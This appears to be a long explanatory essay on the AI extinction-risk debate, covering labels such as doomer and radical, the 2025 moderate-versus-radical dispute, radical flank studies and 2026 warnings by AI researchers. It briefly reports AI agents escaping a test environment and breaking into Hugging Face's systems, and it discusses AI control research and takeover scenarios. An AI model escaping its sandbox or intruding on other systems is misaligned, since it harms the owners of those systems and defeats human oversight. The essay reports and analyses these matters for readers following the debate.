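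### Four meanings of "extreme"

Extreme estimates exist at both ends of the scale. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.9999%, but even Yudkowsky rejects that figure as the result of a fallacious proof. In the 2023 forecasting experiment, the most confident sceptic started at 0.0000001%. That estimate is further from 50% than Yampolskiy's, with log-odds of −20.7 compared with 13.8, but people usually call only high estimates "extreme".

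A plan can be extreme in what it sacrifices, as a shutdown is compared with safety tests, even if the risk justifies it.

Some people are extreme in their methods, and a few have been proud of it. The followers of William Lloyd Garrison, who campaigned against American slavery, demanded unconditional emancipation and refused to compromise. In *Fanaticism*, Cassam (2021) reports that Garrison accepted the label of fanatic for his wing of the movement, and that the scholar Joel Olson regards such zealotry as "a strategy rather than a temperament". Hardly anyone now thinks the demand was extreme. People with a reputation for fanaticism can therefore be right, though plenty of fanatics have been wrong.

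How radical a view seems depends on the audience. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger recalls that until recently most academics dismissed research on aligning AI as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how AI models work internally, compares the reaction to people's suspicion of someone trying to recruit them to a religion. The same research would have seemed quite ordinary on LessWrong.

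Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, combines several of these qualities. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025), he says he spends most of his time on cheap safeguards that AI companies might adopt. Yet he describes those companies as lumbering towards the destruction of the world out of "ignorance, greed, and contemptible personal ambition". One reader doubted that his beliefs were moderate, since he proposes, among other things, making deals with misaligned AI systems in return for useful work, sometimes offering them pieces of the observable universe.

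People with different estimates of the risk can also share a strategy. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post about Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, the philosopher William MacAskill puts existential risk from AI at roughly 1–10%. He adds that Shlegeris and several others are less optimistic than he is but have much the same view of strategy.

People with similar estimates of extinction risk can disagree about whether to build superintelligence. When one opponent of superintelligence was told that his position was radical, he replied that the heads of the major AI companies saw the same significant risk of extinction as he did but were willing to continue anyway. He thought the radical position was to gamble everyone's lives on a vague promise of utopia. He exaggerated how much the company heads agree, but the 2023 extinction statement shows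 that several of them take the danger seriously.

### "Doomer" and "accelerationist"

"Doomer" is older than the debate about AI. In the 2000s it described people who expected oil shortages to bring down industrial society, and around 2018 it became the name of a gloomy young man in an internet meme. Both uses suggest a temperament, so calling someone a doomer hints that their estimate of the risk comes from their mood.

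In the AI debate, people mostly use "doomer" for those they disagree with. Two writers whose estimates would alarm most listeners have kept some distance from the label. Palladium's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly* (2023) begins at a dinner party of researchers, investors and commentators who were all optimistic about AI. When the author said that AI would probably kill everyone, an executive exclaimed that he hadn't known the author was a doomer, and the author replied that he was not necessarily one. Scott Alexander, who puts the risk at about 33%, likewise called himself less of a doomer than some people.

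Critics of the movement's strategy also use the label "doomer". *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay by Landau-Taylor, applies it to the whole camp in its title, though a LessWrong reader pointed out that Landau-Taylor had long been on the edges of the rationalist community himself. The label can also be a neutral, or at least convenient, name. In *The AI Doomers*, a November 2025 podcast episode, Nate Soares and the AI entrepreneur Connor Leahy had an hour to argue for a global halt.

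The episode traces the camp back to the Extropians, techno-optimists of the 1980s. People who had expected technology to transform everything for the better kept their belief in its power but came to expect the change to be for the worse. This history makes it harder to attribute the high estimates to gloom.

"Accelerationist" has a different history because many people chose the label for themselves. In 2010 the British critic Benjamin Noys used "accelerationism" for an idea he opposed, that intensifying capitalism was the way to get beyond it. In 2022 enthusiasts for rapid technological progress adopted the word on Twitter as "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a play on effective altruism. The investor Marc Andreessen endorsed accelerationism in October 2023. Supporters call their opponents "decels", which implies opposition to progress itself. Opponents usually use "accelerationist"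 to mean someone reckless. Neither side's usage indicates how likely the labelled person thinks a catastrophe is.

Other critics question motives directly. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) accepts that people who fear extinction are serious, but says that a powerful tech elite boosts their "doomsaying". An essay by O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, opens by charging that tech "prophets" present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. This suspicion is fair when an executive sells AI while warning about it, but it fits Soares and Yudkowsky poorly, since they want governments to stop the companies from building the product.

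People who start AI companies can also face suspicion. A founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, reported that a prominent effective altruist had publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" for co-founding an AI company. Another member of the community thought the remark was unreasonable.

The same start-up's founders, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), also make a criticism about evidence, which is easier to answer. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they call the AI safety community's stories unfalsifiable and complain that the community has no standard argument for critics to respond to. They have a point about claims that concern only superintelligence, which no experiment on a weaker system could refute. But many worried people also say what they expect from weaker systems. In the 2023 experiment, for example, concerned participants said which test results by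 2030 would lower their estimates of the risk.

### The 2025 dispute over working as a moderate

In his LessWrong post of 20 August 2025, Shlegeris used "radicals" for people who advocate costly restrictions on AI development, such as the campaign group PauseAI and Yudkowsky's institute. He used "moderates" for people who, like him, look for inexpensive measures that companies could take on a small safety budget, and try to get that budget increased a little. He agreed with a criticism he had often heard, that moderates become too friendly to AI companies, but thought that working as a moderate also had a large benefit for people's thinking.

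The advantage comes from the audience. Shlegeris spends much of his time trying to persuade company staff who know AI well. They notice when he bluffs and can pick out a weak step in an argument, which leads him to look for better evidence. He expects some of these conversations to change his mind. He does not need to grab their attention or sound more certain than he is. He also makes specific requests, so he can see whether anyone acts on them.

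He says radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know little about AI and listen only briefly, and that this rewards confidence and slogans. He wrote that people who work on radical policy change often seem to him sloppy and out of touch with reality. He found it odd that LessWrong's members, who are usually alert to how activism affects people's judgement, had paid so little attention to this when they became activists themselves.

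He attached many caveats, saying that he had not settled on an overall opinion and that his own categories were "probably kind of dumb/misleading". He did not think the advantage was a strong reason to believe that moderates had the right strategy. He was excited about many radical projects, had close friends working on them, and could imagine joining one. He thought most of the remaining difference came from real disagreement about the risk and about which measures would help. He also said that working inside a company, which he does not do, carries substantial risks for one's judgement.

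Some of the people he was describing disagreed with his description. The main organiser of PauseAI UK replied that he had thought a lot about how activism affects judgement. A PauseAI volunteer with a background in machine learning disputed the claim that radicals ignore the differences between companies, pointing to a recent campaign specifically about Google DeepMind.

Another critic observed that nearly all the advantages on the post's list apply even more strongly to working as a physicist. A physicist also has a well-informed audience and quick feedback, but will not learn much about AI takeover. The critic compared the post to telling people to look for their keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. How to get a company to spend slightly more on safety is an easier question than how to change the way the world governs AI. A defender at first denied that the two camps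 were trying to answer different questions. When the critic called this totally wrong, the defender took back about half of it, but still thought that many of the questions overlap, such as how fast AI will progress and why it might be dangerous.

An informed audience can also have blind spots. One commenter noted that the moderate's feedback comes from reality as company staff interpret it. Another described how experts' standards can stop a conversation. In this example, someone argues that superintelligence could cause extinction, and a specialist who is used to narrow, testable claims finds a step that is not quite right. Fixing every such step might take a decade, so the person making the argument doesn't try. The specialist concludes that this person doesn't understand the subject, and nobody addresses the larger question. If this happens often, Shlegeris's audience will be very good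 at correcting his errors about safeguards but much worse at telling him when safeguards are not enough.

Another reader asked whether persuading company staff had achieved anything. The reply was that AI companies now research "AI control", meaning ways to limit the harm a model could do even if it were misaligned, and to some extent plan to adopt it, as in Google DeepMind's safety plan. That is a real result of the moderate approach, though planning to adopt AI control is only a start.

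### Friendship with company staff

The post conceded that moderates may become too friendly to AI companies, but one commenter thought it understated how much this matters. The commenter argued that it is harder to see that people may be doing harm when you know them well, and suspected that this is the basic cause of regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they are meant to supervise. The commenter also quoted an article proposing that conservative justices on the US Supreme Court drift left with age because they want to seem reasonable at Washington parties.

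A reply pointed out that moderates mostly deal with the companies' safety researchers, who are not generally doing anything harmful. Those researchers may have adjusted their own views to live with their employers' work, so some of the bias could still reach outsiders through them. The first commenter agreed that this would lessen the effect. The exchange contains no measurements, and the court is a distant analogy, but the worry fits psychologists' findings about people's blindness to their own biases, which suggest that a moderate who has grown too trusting is unlikely to notice.

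Friendship can also affect what people say publicly. Another commenter argued that radicals can speak more frankly about the companies than moderates, who have relationships to protect. Shlegeris agreed that the constraint was real but thought it harmed the group's thinking more than his own, because he could say harsh things in private, including to quite large groups. A third reader replied that the privacy was a drawback, because outsiders who disagreed never got the chance to correct him.

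### Are moderates selected for agreeable beliefs?

Yudkowsky's objection was the harshest. He asked how moderates at Open Philanthropy had come to believe things that, in his view, even others could now see were absurd. His examples were Carlsmith's 5% risk estimate and the funder's "biological anchors" report, which estimated when transformative AI would arrive by comparing the computing power used in AI with that of the brain, and gave a median of about 2050. He argued that moderates are "selected to believe nice-sounding moderate things". In his account, people who follow the evidence will eventually leave that comfortable consensus, and its members will then call them extremists. He added that others become extremists for bad reasons, and that anyone who enjoys being one will go badly wrong.

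This kind of selection could distort a group's opinion even if every member is honest. Suppose ten equally careful analysts put the risk at 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80%, for an average of 22.6%. If the three analysts with the highest estimates seem too strange to invite to conferences, the average among the rest is 6.6%. In a community that values alarm, the three with the lowest estimates might stop getting invitations instead, and the average would rise to 31.4%. Yudkowsky's argument therefore applies to his own circle as well as to Open Philanthropy's.

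Shlegeris replied that his argument had little to do with 2020, when the report came out, because hardly anyone was then asking AI companies for specific safety measures. He and Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague at Redwood Research, also corrected errors in Yudkowsky's examples, and Yudkowsky accepted the corrections. Greenblatt agreed that Carlsmith's method was flawed, but he did not find the 2050 median absurd, even in retrospect. He also said that a few examples of mistaken moderates or radicals could not settle whether the post was right.

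Shlegeris also complained that Yudkowsky had mocked other people's clear predictions without publishing his own. Another commenter quoted a 2021 essay in which Yudkowsky declined to name a year but admitted to behaving as if his median were well before 2050, perhaps around 2040. The Open Philanthropy report gave about a 25% chance by 2040. Moving from 25% to 50% takes evidence of only about 3 to 1, or 1.1 in log-odds, which one participant dismissed as practically nothing. Progress since then has favoured the earlier date, but a median of 2040 was not much wiser than one of 2050.

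John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, defended Yudkowsky on different grounds. He distinguished predictions that fail through bad luck from those that fail because of a bad way of thinking. When someone finds a counterexample to a published proof, mathematicians find the faulty step, which a careful reader could have spotted all along, and ask why everyone missed it. Wentworth thought Yudkowsky was asking the same question about the two reports and answering that people wanted to sound moderate.

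A commenter who had thought about these questions before 2020 answered that the errors had not been obvious at the time, and that calling them obvious afterwards risks hindsight bias. In the commenter's view, onlookers should credit Yudkowsky for predictions he made in advance and ignore later claims that everyone should have known. This seems right. The proof analogy works only if someone points to the faulty step, and nobody in the exchange showed that a wish to sound moderate produced either report. Selection for agreeable views is plausible, but the evidence for it in this case is mostly Yudkowsky's reading of other people's motives.

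### Moderate beliefs and moderate strategies

Another commenter thought that Shlegeris and Yudkowsky were arguing about different things, because Shlegeris had praised moderate strategies while Yudkowsky had attacked moderate beliefs. A person can be moderate in one and not the other. The commenter, for example, held many political beliefs that most people would find outlandish, but voted for whichever party seemed less bad at the time.

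In an essay on politics, the programmer and investor Paul Graham (2019) draws a related distinction between intentional moderates, who choose the middle and have to move whenever the median opinion moves, and accidental moderates, who decide each question separately and happen to average out near the centre. Yudkowsky's criticism is strong against intentional moderates, because a position chosen for being in the middle carries no information about the risk, but it does not apply to someone who has examined the arguments and arrived at 5%.

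One participant asked how anyone could end up with moderate beliefs about AI except by aiming for them. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument may have reached such beliefs without aiming for them. They put the risk at 1%, well below the estimates that were respectable among AI safety researchers, and had no obvious reason to please Open Philanthropy's friends.

### The complaint about the word "radical"

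Several readers accepted much of the argument but disliked its vocabulary. One said that nobody likes being called a radical, so the word biases the discussion from the start. Another argued that the word "smuggles in assumptions about the risk", specifically that people have overestimated the risk. If everyone agreed that AI was about to kill them, few would call it radical to stop AI, however much political change that required.

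The complaint is correct about how people usually understand "radical". Evacuating a city is enormously disruptive, but people do not call it radical when a volcano is erupting. Shlegeris had defined his terms by how burdensome the policy would be, which is a legitimate way to classify plans, but readers assumed the ordinary meaning and thought he was judging whether the risk was high enough to justify the policy.

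Commenters proposed the labels "marginalists" and "reformers", or "marginalists" and "revolutionaries". One reader suggested learning from the left's debate about reform and revolution, which has lasted more than a century. "Marginalist" seems better than "moderate" because it describes how much change a person seeks without implying that their judgement is good.

### How a label changes what people say and ask for

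A busy official who cannot check the arguments may use labels to decide whom to meet. People who expect this choose their words accordingly, and some stop mentioning extinction. Others then hear concern about extinction less often, think it is rarer than it is, and become more cautious about voicing it.

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argues that the speaker's manner also affects how people respond, because they are good at picking up social cues. They are more likely to take extinction seriously if you present it as an obvious and serious threat, and more likely to treat the idea as shameful if you seem ashamed of it. He draws on his own conversations. A confident manner would presumably help a false belief just as much.

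Ridicule also affects onlookers. In the thread under *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, a commenter called Adele defended Yudkowsky's scorn as a useful signal that people should not cooperate with a piece of work. Another, Lukas, replied that scorn combines advice that the work is not worth your time with a threat that the speaker may scorn you too if you take it seriously. "Doomer" can work in the same way, since a guest at the Palladium dinner who privately agreed with the author had just learned that saying so would invite the same label.

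People disagree about how much effective altruists soften their views on AI risk in public. Yudkowsky suspects that when they say it is hard to predict whether superintelligence will kill everyone, they are largely thinking of what one can say in polite company. lukeprog, who works at Open Philanthropy, replied that since 2010 his private view had been much closer to Mowshowitz's version, that everyone probably dies if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like current conditions. In a later argument about whether Yudkowsky's institute was deliberately undermining effective altruists, one critic said that some effective altruists are shy about their beliefs, but that Open Philanthropy's AI staff are less so than many others. Bensinger, who works on the institute's communications, denied wanting to damage the movement and thought the movement's effect on AI risk was probably positive,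 though he was very unsure.

People who oppose regulation benefit when the public thinks all of it is extreme. In a 2024 online discussion of Washington strategy, one participant called this a very common industry tactic. Companies and their allies describe ordinary rules as crazy or authoritarian, warn that anyone who asks for strong policies is making everybody look bad, and urge people to unite behind something that is not a real policy. In the earlier worked example, an official who puts the risk at 2% should reject a shutdown but accept safety tests. If a lobbyist persuades the official that the tests are part of a doomer programme, the official may reject the tests too.

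Another participant replied that every side has reasons to play down the case against it. Groups with radical plans also have donors and admirers, and may prefer not to think about boring practical constraints. That is true, but the tactic works even on officials who know about everyone's incentives, because it saves them from examining each proposal.

### Alfour's case against respectability

Gabriel Alfour designed the campaign strategy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for binding rules against extinction risk. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, argues that the pursuit of respectability has done great damage. He says most lawmakers have never heard of extinction risk from AI, but AI policy organisations behave as though lawmakers knew about it and needed gentle persuasion. In his view, campaigners have to get lawmakers' attention, inform them, persuade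 them and give them something to do. He finds persuasion the easiest of these steps because people naturally care about staying alive.

Experts had told ControlAI that extinction, superintelligence and binding regulation were too extreme for politicians to listen to, and some advised it to talk about current issues instead. ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year, and 112 supported its campaign. Alfour adds that the campaign led to two House of Lords debates in January 2026, one about extinction risk and one about an international moratorium on superintelligence.

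The "spectre" of the title is a habit that Alfour sees throughout the AI safety community. People keep finding defensible alternatives to telling the public plainly about the danger, such as technical research, testing models for AI companies, or campaigns that don't mention extinction. These alternatives feel more professional than sounding the alarm. He thinks the public heard about the risk ten years late because of them.

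A critic in the comments under *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* counted only 35 members of the House of Commons, which has 650, among the 112 signatories. The others sat in the House of Lords or in the Welsh, Scottish and Northern Irish assemblies. He looked up five of the MPs and found only one who had spoken publicly about superintelligence. 33 MPs signed an unrelated motion of 3 February 2026 about the dangers of chatbots, so 35 signatures might show little more than a general dislike of AI.

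The statement's wording also lets a lawmaker sign it without supporting a moratorium or expecting anyone to die. Its signatories note that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority, say that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and ask Britain to deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. Another commenter distinguished such gestures from real political acts, like passing a law that stops companies from making a lot of money, which the commenter thought would need much more persuasion.

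Alfour answered that he wanted to show that the experts were wrong about what politicians would listen to, not to measure the campaign's impact. The evidence for that narrower point is good, because over a hundred lawmakers signed a text about extinction and suffered no evident harm. The signatures are much weaker evidence that his approach reduces the risk more than the work he criticises. The head of CeSIA, a French group that also tries to raise awareness of AI risk, was still impressed by the number of signatures.

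If a group worries mainly about extinction but campaigns about a more respectable subject, people will suspect it, fairly or not, of hiding its real purpose. This happened to ControlAI when it campaigned against deepfakes. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called the campaign misleading and suspected that it was really meant to slow AI down. Alfour rejected the accusation and defended the arguments about fraud and sexual abuse.

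### The case for caution

The participant in the 2024 discussion who most favoured caution thought that people in AI policy rely too much on trying to move the Overton window. Officials have little time and rely on signs of credibility, so a strange proposal can discredit its author, the author's allies and any milder version of the idea. This is the harmful side of the radical flank effect. He regularly heard people in Washington mention "bombing datacenters", a garbled version of Yudkowsky's 2023 essay, as proof that the doomers wanted crazy things. Modest requests are easier to win and, he argued, hard to reverse. His main example was President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report on their most powerful models and would give officials experience to build on, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

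Others with experience of Washington disagreed with the advocate of caution. One noted that Congress now passes few laws, and that those it passes tend to be large. Another had asked between 20 and 40 policymakers what annoyed them in meetings. They mentioned visitors who were uninformed, rude or had nothing specific to ask for, but none complained that ideas were too radical. The sample was informal, and officials may not admit to dismissing people for sounding strange, but the answers suggest that competence matters a great deal. The advocate of caution replied only that the standard of competence rises as the request becomes more ambitious.

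Alfour also makes a moral argument, which does not depend on whether frankness works. He says that someone who believes in extinction risk and advises governments on AI is being dishonest if they do not make that belief clear. This is a strong argument against hiding an estimate, but a much weaker one against making a small request. An adviser can tell a minister that the risk is 30% and still ask only for safety tests, because a shutdown has no chance of passing that year. The minister then knows what the adviser thinks and can ask why the request is so small.

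### A middle position in 2026

In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, the computer scientists behind some of the best-known criticism of extinction estimates, tried to define a position between the camps. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they announced a non-profit research organisation called STABL and placed it on a chart with two axes. One axis shows how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the other shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a new capability and its effects, such as regulation, professional norms and slow-moving organisations.

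| | Bottlenecks matter little | Bottlenecks matter a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **AI could transform society** | "Technological determinism": many AI company heads and some of their strongest critics | STABL and a few others |
| **AI should fit existing institutions** | – | Defenders of the status quo |

Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the chart with medicine. A determinist expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. A defender of the status quo answers that clinical trials will still take years, and often stops there. Kapoor and colleagues would go on to ask how to make trials faster while keeping them safe. They want many kinds of defence against AI's dangers, including aligning AI systems, and consider society's resilience the most neglected.

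In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expected AI to transform the economy over decades. They thought superintelligence, as people usually describe it, was an incoherent concept, and warned that drastic measures against it would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. By 2026 their views had shifted. They expected capabilities to keep improving quickly and took seriously the prospect that AI might automate AI research, though they still doubted that this was close. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. Narayanan and Kapoor also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and on open-ended ones.

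By grouping company heads with their fiercest critics, the chart usefully separates what people expect of AI from what they want done about it. But it has no axis for the probability of catastrophe. STABL's position is high on both axes and falls in the middle only by comparison with the two groups it criticises. A person could agree with all of that position and put the risk of extinction at either 0.1% or 10%.

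How moderate the position looks depends on whether one expects the bottlenecks to hold in a catastrophe. Clinical trials slow down a company that wants to sell a drug legally, but they would not slow down a misaligned AI system that ignored the law. A society resilient enough to survive a pandemic or a wave of cyberattacks might still lose to an opponent that planned around its defences. Someone who thinks such an opponent is unlikely can reasonably regard resilience as a sensible, moderate position, while someone who thinks it is likely will think resilience leaves out the most important precaution.

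## How the range of acceptable opinion on extinction moved

In 2023 the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but little changed in politics. In September 2026 one researcher's resignation post about the same danger drew more than 100 million views within days. Senators from both parties responded, and leaders of four rival companies called for slower development. Far more people with something to lose were now willing to make this familiar argument in public.

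### The Overton window and what moves it

Joseph Overton, a policy analyst at a libertarian think tank in Michigan, developed the idea of the Overton window in the 1990s. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the window contains the positions politicians can safely hold at a given time, and that repetition can bring a fringe position inside it by making it seem sensible. Repetition does not make the position any more likely to be true.

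Several things can move the range of acceptable opinion on extinction. An accident may give people something concrete to point to. An insider's warning carries weight because listeners assume that the insider knows the technology and risks a career by speaking. People may discover that colleagues privately agree with them. A movement's radicals can make its moderates look reasonable by comparison or discredit them by association. Researchers call both radical flank effects.

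When people discover that others privately agree with them, what they say in public can change very suddenly. In an invented example, ten colleagues all think AI could kill everyone. One will say so whatever the others do, another will speak once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to the most timid, who waits for nine. The boldest speaks, the next follows, and soon all ten have spoken. But if the second-boldest needs two people to go first instead of one, the boldest speaks and nobody follows. Private opinion is the same in both cases, but an outsider hears all ten people raise the alarm in the first case and only one in the second.

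A sudden rise in agreement is therefore poor evidence that anyone has learned something new about the risk. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein describe a related process, the availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

### Radical flanks in other movements

The best-known historical evidence comes from the American civil rights movement. In *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, Haines argues that growing black radicalism helped moderate organisations succeed, partly by bringing them money. According to *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, he found that white groups donated heavily to moderate black organisations, and he found no white backlash against the movement's radicals.

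Haines also credits the radicals with helping to bring about new laws. According to a review in Southern Changes, these laws met old demands of moderate groups, such as integrated schools and protection for black voters, so officials who faced both radical and moderate demands seem to have chosen the moderate ones. The reviewer could not tell how Haines chose which organisations to include, and a different selection might show a different pattern.

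History also leaves it uncertain whether radical tactics cause moderates to succeed. A group may turn to radical tactics because a moderate rival is already winning the public's attention. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tried to avoid this problem with two online experiments on 2,772 people.

In the first experiment, participants read about two animal rights groups. The researchers varied the description of the first group at random. Its goal was either to improve conditions on factory farms or to end all human use of animals. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or blocked traffic, doused meat lorries with blood and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated that group.

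In the first experiment, average support for the moderate group was 5.25 when the other group used radical tactics and 5.01 when it did not. The second experiment, on the climate movement, used a longer scale, and the averages were 73.2 and 69.3. Both differences are about a seventh of a standard deviation, which is small but unlikely to be chance. Participants saw the moderate group as less radical by contrast and identified with it more. Support for the other group in the first experiment fell from 3.94 to 2.99 when it used radical tactics.

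Radical goals had much less effect. They made participants identify somewhat more with the moderate group but did not significantly raise support for it. The most radical campaigners on AI mostly pursue far-reaching goals by lawful methods, so these experiments give little reason to expect that a call for a worldwide shutdown will make safety tests more popular. Simpson and colleagues note that their participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes a contrast easier to see than in ordinary life.

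Other experiments have had mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues report two studies in which participants read invented newspaper articles about protests. In one, with 485 people, the protests were against cuts to sustainable catering at a British university, and a radical flank raised support for the moderates. In the other, with 455 people, the protests were against fracking in the United States, and a radical flank instead lowered support for the radicals.

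*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes the largest experiment, in which 8,001 French citizens read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The extreme actions reduced support for the group responsible, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. More extreme actions caused larger reductions, and a more moderate climate group did not benefit.

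In a 2025 review summarised in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, Chamberlain and Madsen concluded that radical flanks usually change support for moderates, but can either raise or lower it. Radicals are more likely to lower it when they use violence. They can raise it without being liked by the public, as long as people can understand their concerns and do not think they have crossed a moral line.

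### The warnings of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That month 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI may soon automate AI research and improve faster than people can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

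The signatories of the 2026 statement asked only for the world to be able to slow down, not for it to do so yet. Their policy proposal never mentions extinction, which the 2023 statement had named without proposing a policy. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said one reason he signed was that the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Something is common knowledge when people know it and also know that everyone else does. The silent colleagues in the invented example lacked this.

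On 9 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic after three years of work there and at OpenAI. In posts reproduced in LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026), he claimed that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. He also accused many executives and senior researchers of choosing their words in the press "to sound sensible" while admitting fear in private. A few days later, he told the BBC that failing to slow down soon carried "a strong chance" of ending humanity in the near term, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026).

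Outsiders cannot check what Coxon heard in private, but several colleagues supported his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10% and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. He added that present models pose little risk, according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees are generally more worried. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, agreed that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone.

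Hubinger's estimate is much higher than it may look beside the 10% median in the latest survey of AI researchers, because Hubinger meant the death of every human within ten years. The survey question also covered disempowerment and set no deadline.

Geoffrey Hinton told BBC Newsnight that week that a 10% chance of this seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that nobody knows how to estimate it, and he had earlier described such figures as gut feelings. He was therefore saying that 10% is within the range of reasonable opinion, which is a weaker claim than a forecast of 10%. Hinton had been giving estimates of 10–20% since he left Google in 2023, so his own view had hardly changed.

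Company leaders followed at the weekend, when Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to improve its best models more slowly. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within 24 hours, according to Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Martin compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither side will slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. A company gives up much less by saying that everyone should slow down together than by slowing down alone.

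Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation the same week Coxon resigned. He wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). He also wrote that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk, and that rapidly improving AI could slip permanently out of human control very soon (The Next Web, *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*). Neither article gives a probability to compare with his 2023 estimate of a 22% chance of a takeover.

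Politicians reacted quickly. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, an independent, was already working on a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, also backed a more cautious approach. President Trump rejected a slowdown because he thought China would gain an advantage. By late 2026, the range of acceptable opinion had widened more than it had shifted. A politician could speak seriously about extinction without seeming eccentric, but could also dismiss it without obvious political consequences.

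### "Lol", science fiction and the demand for details

Coxon had written of "the people building AI" as though they agreed, but some of them objected. The BBC spoke to people who had worked at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind. Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të*, an Albanian account of the interviews, reports that some answered with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought his fear was exaggerated because he gave so little detail or evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to human deaths.

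Laughter does not always mean disbelief, and Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind before founding an AI safety company, attributed some of it to familiarity. Jain said employees had discussed the idea for years, so the thought that AI would kill everyone was not new to them. Jain also thought experts' views were more nuanced than the public argument suggested. Jain's account is good evidence against unanimity, but a few interviews cannot show what share of staff agree with Coxon.

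Others thought the scenarios were far-fetched. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a SentinelOne security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, called them "sci-fi" in Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end* and said such scenarios help companies recruit a certain type of person. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the companies, took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic way for AI to kill all humans. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called the reaction a "doom loop" and expected markets and cooperation within the industry and with government to limit the harm, according to The Next Web.

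A commentator in Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon offered no proof and named no project that regulators could shut down, so his post was more likely to make people anxious than to change anything. Coxon partly conceded this, writing that he needed to work on explaining how AI would end humanity but that specific scenarios were very difficult to convey. He did propose some measures, including agreements between companies to slow down and a temporary ban on making models more capable.

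When asked for details, people who fear superintelligence often reply that a chess beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without being able to predict a single move. The comparison is fair if an AI system would be an opponent, because a detailed plan written by someone less intelligent would be a poor guide to what the system would do. But it depends on the system having hostile aims, which Fraser doubts. Critics who ask how AI would kill everyone therefore need a different answer from those who ask why it would try. Evidence about how AI systems acquire goals would help the second group more than a more vivid story about a virus.

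The two sides agree on more than the exchange suggested. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, says that deployed systems cannot take control of humanity, and Hubinger likewise considers the risk from current models low. Both warn about systems that might arise once AI improves itself. Critics who point to the limits of today's chatbots are therefore mostly denying something neither claims.

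### The suspicion of marketing

Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, and Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing. On the second view, the warning appeals to investors because a product that might end the world must be very powerful. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) calls this "criti-hype", self-criticism that advertises the technology, and complains that journalists repeated round numbers without asking for evidence. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball likewise describes extinction as a story the AI industry has imposed on everyone else.

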